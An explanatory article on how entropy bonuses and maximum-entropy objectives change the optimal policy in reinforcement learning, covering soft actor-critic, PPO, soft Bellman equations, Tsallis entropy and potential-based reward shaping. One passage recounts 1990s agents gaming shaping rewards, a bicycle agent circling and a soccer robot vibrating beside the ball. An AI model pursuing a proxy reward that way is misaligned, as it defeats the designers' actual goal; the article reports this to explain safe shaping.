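# Entropy bonuses and maximum-entropy objectives: how they change the optimal policy in reinforcement learning

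## Rewards, policies and the entropy term

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, to make a sequence of decisions by giving it numerical rewards. An entropy bonus is an extra reward for acting unpredictably. Researchers usually add it so that the agent keeps trying different actions while it learns, but a bonus that stays in the objective also changes which behaviour is optimal. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning (MaxEnt RL) makes this change deliberately, training the agent to maximise the sum of its rewards and the randomness of its present and future choices. Advocates say the resulting behaviour tolerates wrong rewards and changes in the environment. The drawbacks are a bias toward random behaviour and the need to set the temperature, which is the weight given to randomness.

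### States, actions and returns

At each step the agent observes a state, such as a warehouse robot's position and battery charge, and chooses an action. The environment then produces a reward and a new state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action, and a stochastic policy spreads it over several.

The return combines a stream of rewards into a single number, so that policies can be compared. It is the sum of the rewards, usually with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is multiplied by about 0.35, and a reward of 1 at every step gives a return of 10. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a task has no end. The value of a state or an action is the expected return from that point on. Murphy's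 *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the agent's goal, without discounting, as choosing the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. Such a policy is reward-optimal.

If the agent observes the full state and has a finite set of actions, some deterministic policy is always reward-optimal. When a policy mixes two actions in some state, its value there is a weighted average of the two actions' values, which cannot exceed the larger one. Moving all the probability to the better action therefore loses nothing, and doing this in every state gives a deterministic policy at least as good as the original. If two actions tie for best, any mixture of them is also optimal. The argument requires full observation. A robot without memory that cannot tell two corridors apart, one needing a left turn and the other a right, may do better by choosing at random than by always turning the same way.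 Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, start from the fully observed case. Since the conventional optimum there is deterministic, a designer who wants stochastic behaviour for its own sake has to use an objective that promotes it.

### Entropy and the new objective

Entropy measures how spread out the action probabilities are. For a policy π in state s it is

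H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) ln π(a|s),

and the natural logarithm makes the unit the nat. A policy that picks between two actions with a fair coin has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. With a coin that lands on one side 99 times in 100 the figure drops to 0.056, and a deterministic choice has entropy zero. The maximum for n actions is ln n, which the policy reaches when all of them are equally likely.

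For continuous actions, such as the torque on a robot's joint, entropy is an integral over a probability density instead of a sum, and it can be negative. A uniform policy over an interval of width 0.1 has an entropy of ln 0.1, or −2.30 nats, and a Gaussian policy has negative entropy once its standard deviation falls below about 0.24. Entropy also depends on the units of the action. Expressing a steering angle in degrees instead of radians adds about 4.05 nats, even though the behaviour is the same.

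Researchers also compute the entropy of the states an agent visits, of whole courses of behaviour, or of the complete answers a language model writes. Taricco (2026), in *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warns that these quantities are mathematically related but not interchangeable. The usual entropy bonus is computed from the action probabilities in a given state. For a language model, the action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word.

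In the discounted form that Taricco gives, MaxEnt RL seeks the policy that maximises

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ],

where r is the reward and E averages over everything that chance and the policy can bring about. The temperature α (alpha) is the price of entropy in units of reward: at α = 0.5, one nat is worth half a point. As α goes to zero, the ordinary objective returns.

In a single decision where action A gives a reward of 1, action B gives 0, and α is 0.5, the reward-optimal policy always chooses A and scores 1. Choosing A 90% of the time lowers the expected reward to 0.9 but adds an entropy bonus of 0.5 × 0.325 = 0.163, for a higher total of 1.063. Choosing each action half the time scores only 0.847. The best policy under the new objective is therefore stochastic, even though both rewards are known and there is nothing left to explore.

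If both rewards are multiplied by ten, always choosing A scores 10 and the nine-in-ten mixture scores 9.163, so the ranking reverses. Under the ordinary objective, the ranking would stay the same because every policy's return grows by the same factor. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) describe this difference as a practical nuisance, since each new reward scale needs its own temperature, and they propose a way to tune the temperature automatically.

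### What the added term does to a proxy

The reward in the formula is usually already a proxy, something measurable that tracks what the designers want, because they can rarely write down the goal itself. For a driver choosing a route, one such proxy is travel time. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) compared the fastest routes with the routes that Pittsburgh taxi drivers took, and the two shared 72.4% of their distance on average. A model that learned its reward function from the drivers' own choices reached 78.8%. The gap is modest, and crude speed estimates may explain part of it, but it fits the assumption that drivers also care about things like safety, stress and fuel.

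A proxy reward can differ from what the designer wants, and an entropy term adds a second gap, because the agent optimises the proxy plus a bonus for randomness that the designer may never have wanted for its own sake. A nat of entropy adds the same α to the objective whether the agent is choosing between two equivalent aisles or deciding how close to walk to a staircase. Only the rewards distinguish the two cases, and they are the part of the objective most likely to be wrong. The main dispute about leaving the term in is whether the second gap compounds the first or, as advocates of MaxEnt RL argue, hedges against it.

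### Three ways of adding randomness

People use "adding randomness" for practices with quite different consequences. In the mildest, the agent acts noisily only while it collects data. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which learns a deterministic policy, randomly perturbs its actions during training to explore more of the environment. In *Soft Actor-Critic*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) turned this noise off when they evaluated DDPG. The noise affects which experience the algorithm gathers, but it doesn't change the optimal policy because it isn't part of the objective.

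A designer can also add an entropy bonus to the objective and gradually reduce its weight to zero. The bonus changes the optimal policy only while its weight is positive. Any lasting effect comes from how the bonus changed the course of learning, because an agent that kept trying varied actions for longer may settle on a different, possibly better, policy.

If the entropy term's weight stays positive to the end of training, the agent has no reason to become deterministic however much it learns, and training converges, if all goes well, on the solution to a different problem from maximising reward alone. Removing the randomness afterwards does not fully undo this, because the entropy term has already shaped the values from which the policy learned. For instance, it raises the value of states where the agent can act at random without losing much reward. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues tested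 their trained entropy-maximising agent on a simulated four-legged robot, using the mean of its action distribution instead of sampling from it, and this generally raised the return. They add that the mean action is not, in general, the action that maximises return. The disputes about bias and robustness concern an entropy term that stays in the objective permanently.

### From taxi drivers to robots

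Researchers working on control problems studied objectives with a permanent term of this type before 2008; Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues cite work by Kappen from 2005 and by Todorov from 2007. Ziebart came to the term from a different problem, describing how people behave. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that accounts for an expert's demonstrations, as Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. But too many reward functions account for the same demonstrations. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes any behaviour optimal. Even if the model must match the demonstrations on average, say in miles of motorway and number of left turns, many distributions over routes meet that requirement.

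In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues used the principle of maximum entropy, which they took from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, to choose among the distributions that match the data. They chose the one with the greatest entropy because it adds no further assumptions. In the resulting model, routes with equal reward are equally likely and routes with higher reward are exponentially more likely. The data covered more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks, on a network of over 300,000 road segments. The model's most likely route matched at least 90% of the driver's distance on 53.0% of test trips, compared with 50.4% for a model that assigned probabilities one turn at a time.

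An example from the same paper shows the weakness of the rival model, which spreads probability turn by turn. Three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. The rival model gives the separate route a probability of one half and the other two a quarter each, while the maximum-entropy model gives each route a third. Randomness over a whole journey therefore differs from randomness at each junction taken alone. MaxEnt RL inherits the whole-journey view, so entropy at later steps counts toward the value of the present action.

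The 2008 model could handle chance events only by approximation. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) handled them properly by letting each action depend on the states seen so far but not on future states. The solution resembles value iteration, the standard procedure for computing reward-optimal policies, but replaces the maximum over actions at each step with a softened maximum, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. Restoring the hard maximum recovers the ordinary optimum. Ziebart's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), applied the idea to drivers, pedestrians and game players.

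Most of these applications involved prediction. The 2010 paper also describes a controller for a simulated helicopter, but there too entropy was used to infer a cost function from imperfect demonstrations of hovering. Entropy is clearly justified in predicting people, because people vary and the modeller is uncertain about what they will do next. That justification does not automatically apply to a robot whose designer has already fixed the reward.

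Several earlier methods had used an entropy term to prescribe behaviour, generally with lookup tables or simple families of policies such as Gaussians. In 2017, Haarnoja and colleagues introduced soft Q-learning, which used neural networks to learn much more flexible policies over continuous actions. They took the reward as given and trained simulated swimming and walking robots to maximise reward plus entropy. Under the optimal policy for this objective, an action's probability rises exponentially with its value. The researchers wanted an agent that would learn many ways of doing a task. Such an agent explores better when several distinct solutions exist, and a robot that can already move forward in many ways is a good starting point for learning one particular gait.

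Haarnoja and colleagues introduced soft actor-critic in 2018. They write that the maximum-entropy framework "alters the RL objective", and that the original objective can be recovered by adjusting the temperature. They distinguish their method from earlier algorithms that used entropy only as a regulariser, to restrain the policy mildly. Their evidence for keeping the term concerned training more than the final policy. On a simulated humanoid with 21 action dimensions, five runs of the new algorithm gave similar results, while five runs of a deterministic variant without entropy differed widely. Because the variant removed both the stochastic policy and the entropy term, the comparison doesn't show which of them made learning more stable, and a temporary entropy bonus might have worked as well.

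### Two algorithms: SAC and PPO

Soft actor-critic (SAC) trains two neural networks, a critic and an actor. The critic estimates soft values, which are future reward plus weighted future entropy. The actor learns to favour actions with high soft values while remaining random. SAC can learn from old experience as well as new, and it is the most widely used MaxEnt RL algorithm for continuous actions.

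*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which gathers new experience with the current policy and makes actions that did better than expected more likely. A clipped objective removes the incentive to change the policy too much in one update. The entropy bonus is optional. Schulman and colleagues suggest it to ensure enough exploration, but they left it out when they compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks.

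The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) introduces PPO's bonus as an aid to exploration. That accurately describes the motive, but if the coefficient stays positive until training stops, as it can, the bonus is a permanent part of the objective too. SAC counts entropy in the critic as well as the actor, so an action gains value by leading to states where the agent can later act at random. PPO's standard bonus has a narrower effect because it rewards entropy only in the states the agent has just visited and does not change the value estimates.

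## The policy that is optimal under an entropy term

Unlike PPO's standard entropy bonus, SAC's objective includes entropy at later steps. This difference disappears when there is only one decision, so the same calculation gives the optimal policy for both. Solving the many-step case means repeating that calculation at each step.

### One decision

Suppose each action a pays a known reward r(a). The agent chooses probabilities π(a) that maximise expected reward plus α times entropy,

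Σₐ π(a) r(a) − α Σₐ π(a) ln π(a),

and the probabilities must sum to 1. A Lagrange multiplier takes care of that constraint. Add λ(1 − Σₐ π(a)) to the objective, where λ is a number still to be found, and set the derivative with respect to each probability to zero:

r(a) − α ln π(a) − α − λ = 0 for every action a.

Solving for π(a) gives exp(r(a)/α) multiplied by a factor that is the same for all actions. Because the probabilities sum to 1, that factor must be 1/Z, where Z is the sum of the exponentials:

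π(a) = exp(r(a)/α) / Z, with Z = Σ_b exp(r(b)/α).

This is the softmax distribution. The objective is strictly concave in the probabilities, so no other policy does as well.

Taking logarithms of the solution gives r(a) − α ln π(a) = α ln Z. The left side is the contribution of one action, its reward plus α times −ln π(a), a quantity that is large for rare actions and averages to the entropy. At the optimum every action contributes the same amount, so the average is that amount too. The soft value of the decision is therefore

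V = α ln Σₐ exp(r(a)/α).

Any other policy scores below V by exactly α times its KL divergence from the softmax policy. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero only when they are identical. In the earlier example with rewards 1 and 0 and α = 0.5, the softmax policy chooses the better action 88.1% of the time and scores 1.0635. A policy that chooses it 90% of the time scores 1.0625, so the objective is almost flat near its maximum.

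A two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers, shows how α changes the optimal policy. Suppose the arms give rewards of 2 and 1. At α = 1, the exponentials of reward divided by α are 7.389 and 2.718, which give probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269. The expected reward is 1.731, which is 0.269 less than the better arm's reward. Adding the entropy of 0.582 nats gives a soft value of 2.313. At α = 0.1, the exponents become 20 and 10, and the agent pulls the worse arm about once in 22,000 tries.

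| Temperature α | Probability of the better arm | Expected reward | Entropy (nats) | Soft value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 1.99995 | 0.0005 | 2.000005 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 1.731 | 0.582 | 2.313 |
| 10 | 0.525 | 1.525 | 0.692 | 8.444 |

With n actions, the soft value lies between the largest reward and the largest reward plus α ln n. At high temperatures, it is a poor guide to the actions' rewards.

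### Many decisions

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, extends the result by working backward from the end of a task. At the last step the agent faces the single decision above. One step earlier, an action brings an immediate reward and then a next state s′, whose soft value is already known from the last step. The agent again faces a single decision, with the reward replaced by

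Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)],

where E averages over the states that may follow. The same derivation then gives

V(s) = α ln Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/α) and π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α).

The equations for Q and V together form the soft Bellman equation. The logarithm of a sum in this equation is the softened maximum from the 2010 paper by Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey.

When a task has no last step, one can start from any guess for V and apply the equations repeatedly. The error in the soft value is at most the largest error in the Q values used to compute it, and discounting multiplies that bound by γ in each round. At γ = 0.9, 44 rounds cut the largest error to under 1% of its starting size. The estimates therefore converge to a single solution. Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019) proved in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes* that the policy computed from this solution is the unique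 optimum.

Q(s, a) excludes the bonus for the choice in state s, because it describes what happens after the agent has taken action a. It includes the bonus for every later choice through V(s′). This is why the driver in Ziebart's example takes each of three equally good routes from A to B a third of the time, even though two of them share their first stretch. Suppose every route has return R, received on arrival, with no discounting. At the fork where the two routes separate, the driver has two equal options, so the soft value is R + α ln 2. At A, the shared stretch therefore has a Q-value of R + α ln 2, while the separate route has a Q-value of R. The softmax turns that difference into odds of two to one, so the driver takes the shared stretch with probability 2/3 and then chooses either route with equal probability at the fork.

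Under PPO's standard bonus, both options at A would have value R, and the driver would choose each half the time. Under the full maximum-entropy objective, the fork adds as much value as an extra reward of 0.69α, so the driver would still favour the shared stretch even if the separate route gave slightly more reward.

The soft Bellman equation can also be written for each action separately, as V(s) = r(s, a) − α ln π(a|s) + γ E[V(s′)]. *Path Consistency Learning in Tsallis Entropy Regularized MDPs* (Nachum, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2018) describes how an earlier algorithm uses this form. If a policy and a value function satisfy the equation for every state and action, both are optimal, so the algorithm trains its networks to reduce the squared difference between the two sides along stretches of recorded experience. Because the equation holds for every action, that experience may come from a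 policy other than the one being trained.

For continuous actions, an integral replaces the sum. *A Fisher-Rao gradient flow for entropy-regularised Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2023) proves that the resulting equation has a unique bounded solution. Its integral uses a reference measure, which assigns a baseline weight to each region of the action space. This makes explicit the choice of units that affects the entropy of continuous actions. In practice, an algorithm can rarely sample from the exact softmax density. As Geist and colleagues explain, SAC trains its actor to minimise the KL divergence from the softmax of the critic's values. If that softmax has two separate peaks, an actor restricted to Gaussian distributions can only approximate it.

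### What the formula implies

The ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on the difference between their values, measured in units of α:

π(a|s) / π(b|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − Q(s, b))/α).

An action whose value is α below the best is 2.7 times less likely than the best action, and one that is 10α below is about 22,000 times less likely. No finite difference reduces the probability to zero. The derivative of the entropy term, −α ln π(a) − α, grows without limit as π(a) approaches zero, so raising an action's probability from zero to a small enough value always increases the entropy term by more than it lowers the expected reward. This matters more when the agent acts often. A robot that makes the α = 0.1 bandit's decision ten times a second will choose the worse action about once every 37 minutes. Nachum and colleagues warn that, for this reason, softmax policies may not be safe to execute.

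With an entropy term, the optimal policy gives equal probability to actions with equal soft values, whereas under reward alone any mixture of tied actions is optimal. Lee, Choi and Oh (2017), in *Sparse Markov Decision Processes with Causal Sparse Tsallis Entropy Regularization*, give the example of a self-driving car with several equally good routes. If an accident blocks one, a car that has learned them all can switch without computing a new route. Actions that lead to the same reward can still differ in soft value. In the route example, both options at A lead to the same reward, but one has a higher soft value because it leaves a choice open.

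As α approaches zero, the logarithm of the sum of exponentials approaches the maximum, soft values approach plain values, and the policy approaches a reward-optimal one. If several policies are reward-optimal, the limit is the one with the greatest total entropy. In the route example, α cancels out of the odds, so each route keeps a probability of one third however small α becomes. As α grows, the policy in a single decision approaches the uniform distribution. Over many steps, it approaches the policy with the greatest total entropy, which need not be uniform in each state. In the route example, the shared stretch still has a probability of two thirds.

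Multiplying every reward by a positive constant c has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing α by c. The objective becomes c × return + α × entropy, which equals c × (return + (α/c) × entropy), and the outer factor of c doesn't change which policy maximises it. If the bandit's arms pay 20 and 10 at α = 1, the probabilities are the same as for 2 and 1 at α = 0.1. Levine notes that an explicit temperature therefore adds no generality, since a designer could multiply the reward by 1/α instead. Gleave and Toyer include positive scaling among the reward changes that preserve the reward-optimal policy, but leave it out of their corresponding theorem for soft-optimal policies.

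### Matching a distribution over trajectories

A trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions. If the environment is deterministic and there is no discounting, the probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its actions. Substituting the soft-optimal policy turns the exponent into a sum of terms (rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ))/α. Each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel, leaving

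p(τ) = exp((R(τ) − V(s₀))/α),

where R(τ) is the return of trajectory τ and s₀ is the starting state. At α = 1, a trajectory with a return of 10 is 2.7 times as likely as one with a return of 9, wherever along the way the two part.

One can also start from this distribution and look for the policy that reproduces it. The KL divergence of the policy's trajectories from the target is their average log-probability under the policy minus their average log-probability under the target. The first average is the negative of the policy's total entropy, and the second is the expected return divided by α, minus a constant. Minimising the divergence is therefore the same as maximising expected return plus α times entropy, as Levine shows. Under this interpretation, a reward function specifies how often each trajectory should occur, as well as which is best.

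With discounting, the match is no longer exact. If γ = 0.9, the fork comes one step after A, and the discounted returns are still equal, the driver gives the entropy at the fork 90% of its full weight. The driver then takes the separate route with probability 0.349 and each of the other two with probability 0.326. Levine treats discounting as a 1 − γ chance that the episode ends at each step, which makes the environment random.

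In a random environment, the target also includes the probability that the environment produces each sequence of states. The policy controls only the actions, so it usually cannot match a target that favours lucky outcomes and can only get as close as the environment's dynamics allow.

### Why conditioning on success leads to risk-seeking

*Control as inference* extends the probabilistic reading by treating the choice of actions as an inference problem. Levine adds to each step a binary variable that marks the step as "optimal" with probability exp(r/α), after subtracting the maximum reward from r to keep the probability at or below 1. A step with a reward α ln 2 below the maximum then has an even chance of being marked optimal. The procedure assumes that every step was optimal and uses Bayes' rule to infer which actions the agent took, starting from a uniform prior over actions. According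 to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the practical appeal is that every method of approximate inference becomes a candidate reinforcement learning algorithm.

In a deterministic environment the inferred actions follow the soft-optimal policy exactly. In a random one, the same inference values an action at

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + α ln E[exp(V(s′)/α)],

again without discounting. The soft Bellman equation has E[V(s′)] in place of the last term. The exponential gives a good outcome far more weight than its probability warrants, and a terrible outcome contributes almost nothing.

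Gleave and Toyer illustrate the problem with an agent that can take a long, safe path to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. The shortcut's expected reward is −49.5, but without discounting and at α = 1, the inference formula gives it a value of ln(0.5e¹ + 0.5e⁻¹⁰⁰), or 0.307, so the inferred policy takes it a third of the time. If success on the shortcut were worth 2 instead of 1, that policy would take it 58% of the time. The soft Bellman equation uses the expected value, so the resulting policy takes the shortcut with a probability of about 10⁻²².

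The error comes from treating success as already known. Given that every step was optimal, an agent that took the shortcut must have been lucky, so Bayes' rule revises the probability that the shortcut works as well as the probability of choosing it. A policy based on this inference behaves as if the agent could influence its luck. When returns vary only a little, the formula is approximately expected return plus the variance divided by 2α, so riskier actions score higher for the same expected return. Maximising the entropy of whole trajectories introduces a similar bias, as Gleave and Toyer point out, because that entropy includes the environment's randomness, which favours actions with uncertain outcomes.

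Levine's remedy is variational inference, which looks for the best approximation within a restricted family of distributions. Here the transition probabilities are fixed to the environment's true ones, and only the action probabilities may vary. The method maximises a lower bound on the log-probability that every step is optimal, obtained from Jensen's inequality (the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms). The fixed transition probabilities cancel from the bound, leaving the expected return divided by α, plus the policy's entropy. This is the MaxEnt RL objective, and its solution satisfies the soft Bellman equation with E[V(s′)]. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) derives the objective in the same way.

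Eysenbach and Levine (2019) are not satisfied with this remedy. In *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, they argue that if a designer has to maximise a lower bound because maximising the likelihood gives bad behaviour, the likelihood was probably not the right objective. They look for a justification in problems where the reward is uncertain or an adversary chooses it. Their objection is persuasive against the idea that probability theory alone justifies an entropy term. It does not affect the derivation of the soft-optimal policy, which starts from reward plus entropy and needs no inference.

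### Other entropies and penalties

Geist and colleagues generalise the calculation by replacing the entropy term with a penalty Ω(π), which can be any strongly convex function of the action probabilities. In each state the agent maximises its expected Q minus Ω(π). The maximum is the convex conjugate of Ω, and its gradient gives the optimal probabilities. Setting Ω to −α times entropy recovers the log-sum-exp value and the softmax policy. The proofs of convergence and uniqueness hold for every such penalty, and so does the main consequence, which they state as "Regularization changes the optimal policy". *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) uses the framework for agents that observe only part of the state.

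One objective in this family penalises the KL divergence from a uniform policy. With n actions, the penalty equals α ln n minus α times the entropy, so it leads to the same softmax policy as long as every state has the same number of actions. If the number varies, α ln n varies too, and the optimal policy can change. In the route example, the KL penalty is zero for an even split at the fork, so the driver gets no bonus for having a choice there. The driver then takes the separate route half the time, as in the turn-by-turn model that Ziebart and colleagues criticised.

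To get the stability of a penalty without its effect on the final policy, a designer can penalise distance from the previous policy instead of from a fixed baseline. Geist and colleagues analyse this approach as a form of mirror descent, an optimisation method that takes each step relative to the current solution. The penalty is zero when the policy stops changing, so the original optimum can remain the target even though every update is regularised. *Fast Regularized Policy Mirror Descent with One-Step TD Updates* (2026) continues this line of work.

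Other penalties change the shape of the policy. Softmax gives every poor action a little probability, and with many poor actions the total becomes large. If one arm of a bandit pays 2 and nine arms pay 1, the softmax policy at α = 1 chooses the best arm only 23% of the time. Lee and colleagues replace the usual entropy with a version of Tsallis entropy, a family that includes the usual entropy as a special case. Theirs is

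½ (1 − Σₐ π(a)²),

and the optimal policy for a single decision becomes

π(a) = max(0, r(a)/α − c),

where the threshold c makes the probabilities sum to 1. The derivative of this entropy stays finite as a probability approaches zero, so a poor enough action gets no probability at all. In the bandit with rewards 2 and 1, the worse arm's probability is exactly zero for any α up to 1. At α = 2 it is 0.25, compared with 0.378 under softmax. With nine arms paying 1, the policy at α = 1 still always chooses the best arm.

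Lee and colleagues compared the two kinds of policy on a simulated moving point with four goals. Increasing the number of possible velocities from 9 to 49 hurt the Tsallis policy less than the other. Nachum and colleagues also found an advantage for the Tsallis version when there were many actions, in algorithmic tasks and in control tasks whose continuous actions were divided into discrete ones. However, the Tsallis equations are harder to work with. A policy and value function that satisfy the one-action-at-a-time equation for the usual entropy are optimal, but satisfying the Tsallis version guarantees only that the policy is within α/(1 − γ) of the regularised optimum. Giving actions zero probability is also risky during learning. If the agent wrongly rates a good action as poor and collects experience only with its current policy, it may stop trying that action and never correct the mistake.

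## Why the policy-invariance theorem does not cover entropy bonuses

Designers often add rewards to help an agent learn, and a 1999 theorem identifies a large class of these additions that leave the reward-optimal policies unchanged. The theorem does not apply to entropy bonuses, although they are also added rewards and are usually meant to help learning.

### Added rewards that cancel out

An agent that earns 1 for reaching a distant goal and 0 otherwise has little to learn from. Designers therefore add shaping rewards for signs of progress, and the agent may pursue these instead of the goal. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias et al., 2024) describes two cases from the 1990s. An agent rewarded for riding a bicycle toward a goal rode in small circles, and a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball stood next to it and vibrated.

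Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to each step the reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Without discounting, the shaping term F adds reward when the agent moves to a state of higher potential and subtracts the same amount when it moves back, so F sums to zero over any path that returns to its starting state. The theorem states that adding F leaves the set of reward-optimal policies unchanged for any potential and any environment dynamics.

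The proof adds up the discounted shaping rewards over N steps:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

This sum telescopes because every potential between the first and the last appears once with each sign and cancels. In a task that never ends, with γ below 1 and a bounded potential, the remaining term γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero as N grows. Shaping then subtracts Φ(s₀) from the return, whatever the agent does. Starting the sum from any later state s gives Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s), where Q′ is the action value with shaping. Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, shaping doesn't change which action is best.

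Tasks that end need an extra condition, because the agent can influence γᴺΦ(s_N) by choosing where to finish. If one exit has a potential of 5 and another has 0, the agent may head for the first just for its higher potential. Forbes and colleagues credit Grzes (2017) with the solution of setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode.

The choice of potential still affects how fast the agent learns. Ng and colleagues suggested using the optimal value of each state as the potential when the designer knows it. The best action then earns a shaped reward of zero on average and every worse action earns less, so the agent only has to look one step ahead to find the best action.

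### The entropy bonus on a bandit

An entropy bonus does not have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), but that alone does not prove that it changes the optimum. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that adding a second copy of the original reward does not have this form either, yet it preserves the reward-optimal policies. The two-armed bandit with rewards of 2 and 1 proves that an entropy bonus can change the optimum.

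If the bandit has a potential of 5 before the pull and 0 afterward, shaping subtracts 5 from both arms' rewards, which become −3 and −4. The gap between them is still 1, and every policy's expected reward falls by 5.

With an entropy bonus at α = 1, the amount added depends on the policy. Always pulling the better arm gets no bonus, choosing either arm with equal probability gets 0.693, and the softmax policy gets 0.582. The softmax policy has the highest total of reward and bonus, and it pulls the worse arm 26.9% of the time. Its bonus for each action is −α ln π(a|s), which is 0.313 for the better arm and 1.313 for the worse one, a difference that exactly offsets the gap in reward.

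The bonus depends on both the action and the policy, whereas a state potential depends on neither. Dependence on the action is the smaller obstacle. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) describes how Wiewiora and colleagues (2003) extended the theorem to potentials Φ(s, a) that depend on the action. Shaping can then change the ranking of the learned values, but it shifts each value by a known amount, Φ(s, a), which the agent adds back before choosing an action.

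A more basic problem is that the bonus depends on the policy, so it is not a reward function. A reward function assigns the same reward to an action however often the agent takes it. If the designer fixes the bonuses for the two arms at 0.313 and 1.313, both arms give a total reward of 2.313, and every policy is optimal, not just the softmax policy.

The same thing happens over many steps. If π is the soft-optimal policy and V the soft value, the soft Bellman equation gives

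r(s, a) − α ln π(a|s) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

The right side is the average shaping reward for the potential −V. Freezing the bonus therefore makes the entire reward a shaping reward, so by the theorem the agent should be indifferent between all policies. The soft-optimal policy is uniquely best because the bonus for an action grows as the agent takes that action less often.

### Shaping a task that already has an entropy term

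Whether an entropy bonus is a form of shaping is a separate question from whether shaping is safe when the objective already contains an entropy term. Potential-based shaping is safe in that case because it leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged. Gleave and Toyer prove this, and *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) reaches the same result by another route.

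Gleave and Toyer add the potential back to the soft value with shaping and show that the result satisfies the soft Bellman equation for the original reward. That equation has only one solution, so shaping lowers the soft value of every action in a state by Φ(s). The logarithm of the sum of exponentials of these values also falls by Φ(s), and the softmax probabilities stay the same because they depend only on the differences between the values. In the bandit, arms with rewards of −3 and −4 have the same probabilities, 0.731 and 0.269, as arms with rewards of 2 and 1. The result also extends to PPO's narrower bonus, because shaping lowers the plain values of all actions in a state equally.

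Adamczyk and colleagues use the theorem to transfer knowledge between tasks. An agent that has learned to reach one goal in a maze can use its soft values as the potential when it learns to reach another. This does not change the new task's soft-optimal policy, even if the old values are a poor guide to the new goal. In their experiments, this shaping sped up learning.

Rescaling the reward, by contrast, does change the soft-optimal policy, because it acts like a change of temperature. Other harmless-looking changes also affect it. Raising the worse arm's reward from 1 to 1.9 doesn't affect the reward-optimal policy, but it lowers the soft-optimal probability of the better arm to 0.525. Citing a 2021 result by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, Adamczyk and colleagues conclude that potential-based shaping is the only addition that always preserves the soft-optimal policy. (This ignores additions that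 average to zero over the possible next states, which no policy can exploit.)

Another of their results shows how the entropy term affects the optimum. Their objective uses the KL penalty, which allows any reference policy in place of the uniform one. If the designer replaces the reference π₀ with π₁, adding α ln(π₀(a|s)/π₁(a|s)) to the reward leaves the optimum unchanged. This correction differs between actions, so no state potential could produce it. Even a uniform reference therefore encodes a preference about actions, which is traded off against the reward.

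### Converting a bonus so that it preserves the optimum

Some researchers have tried to convert arbitrary bonuses into a form that leaves the reward-optimal policies unchanged. An early method learned a potential from any expert advice. Behboudian and colleagues showed that this method could change the optimal policy, and that after they corrected it, good advice no longer sped up learning. Their alternative, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), gradually reduces the influence of the advice to zero.

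Forbes and colleagues developed their conversions for intrinsic motivation, meaning bonuses that reward an agent for things like reaching unfamiliar states. Potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM) adds the bonus as usual until the last step of the episode, then subtracts all the earlier bonuses, scaled up to offset discounting. At γ = 0.99, for a bonus of 1 received 100 steps before the end, it subtracts 2.73 on the last step. The discounted total is zero for every course of action, so the bonus can guide learning without changing which policy is best. Generalised reward matching (GRM) can subtract each bonus sooner, for instance ten steps after adding it. Both methods require that a bonus not depend on the agent's later actions.

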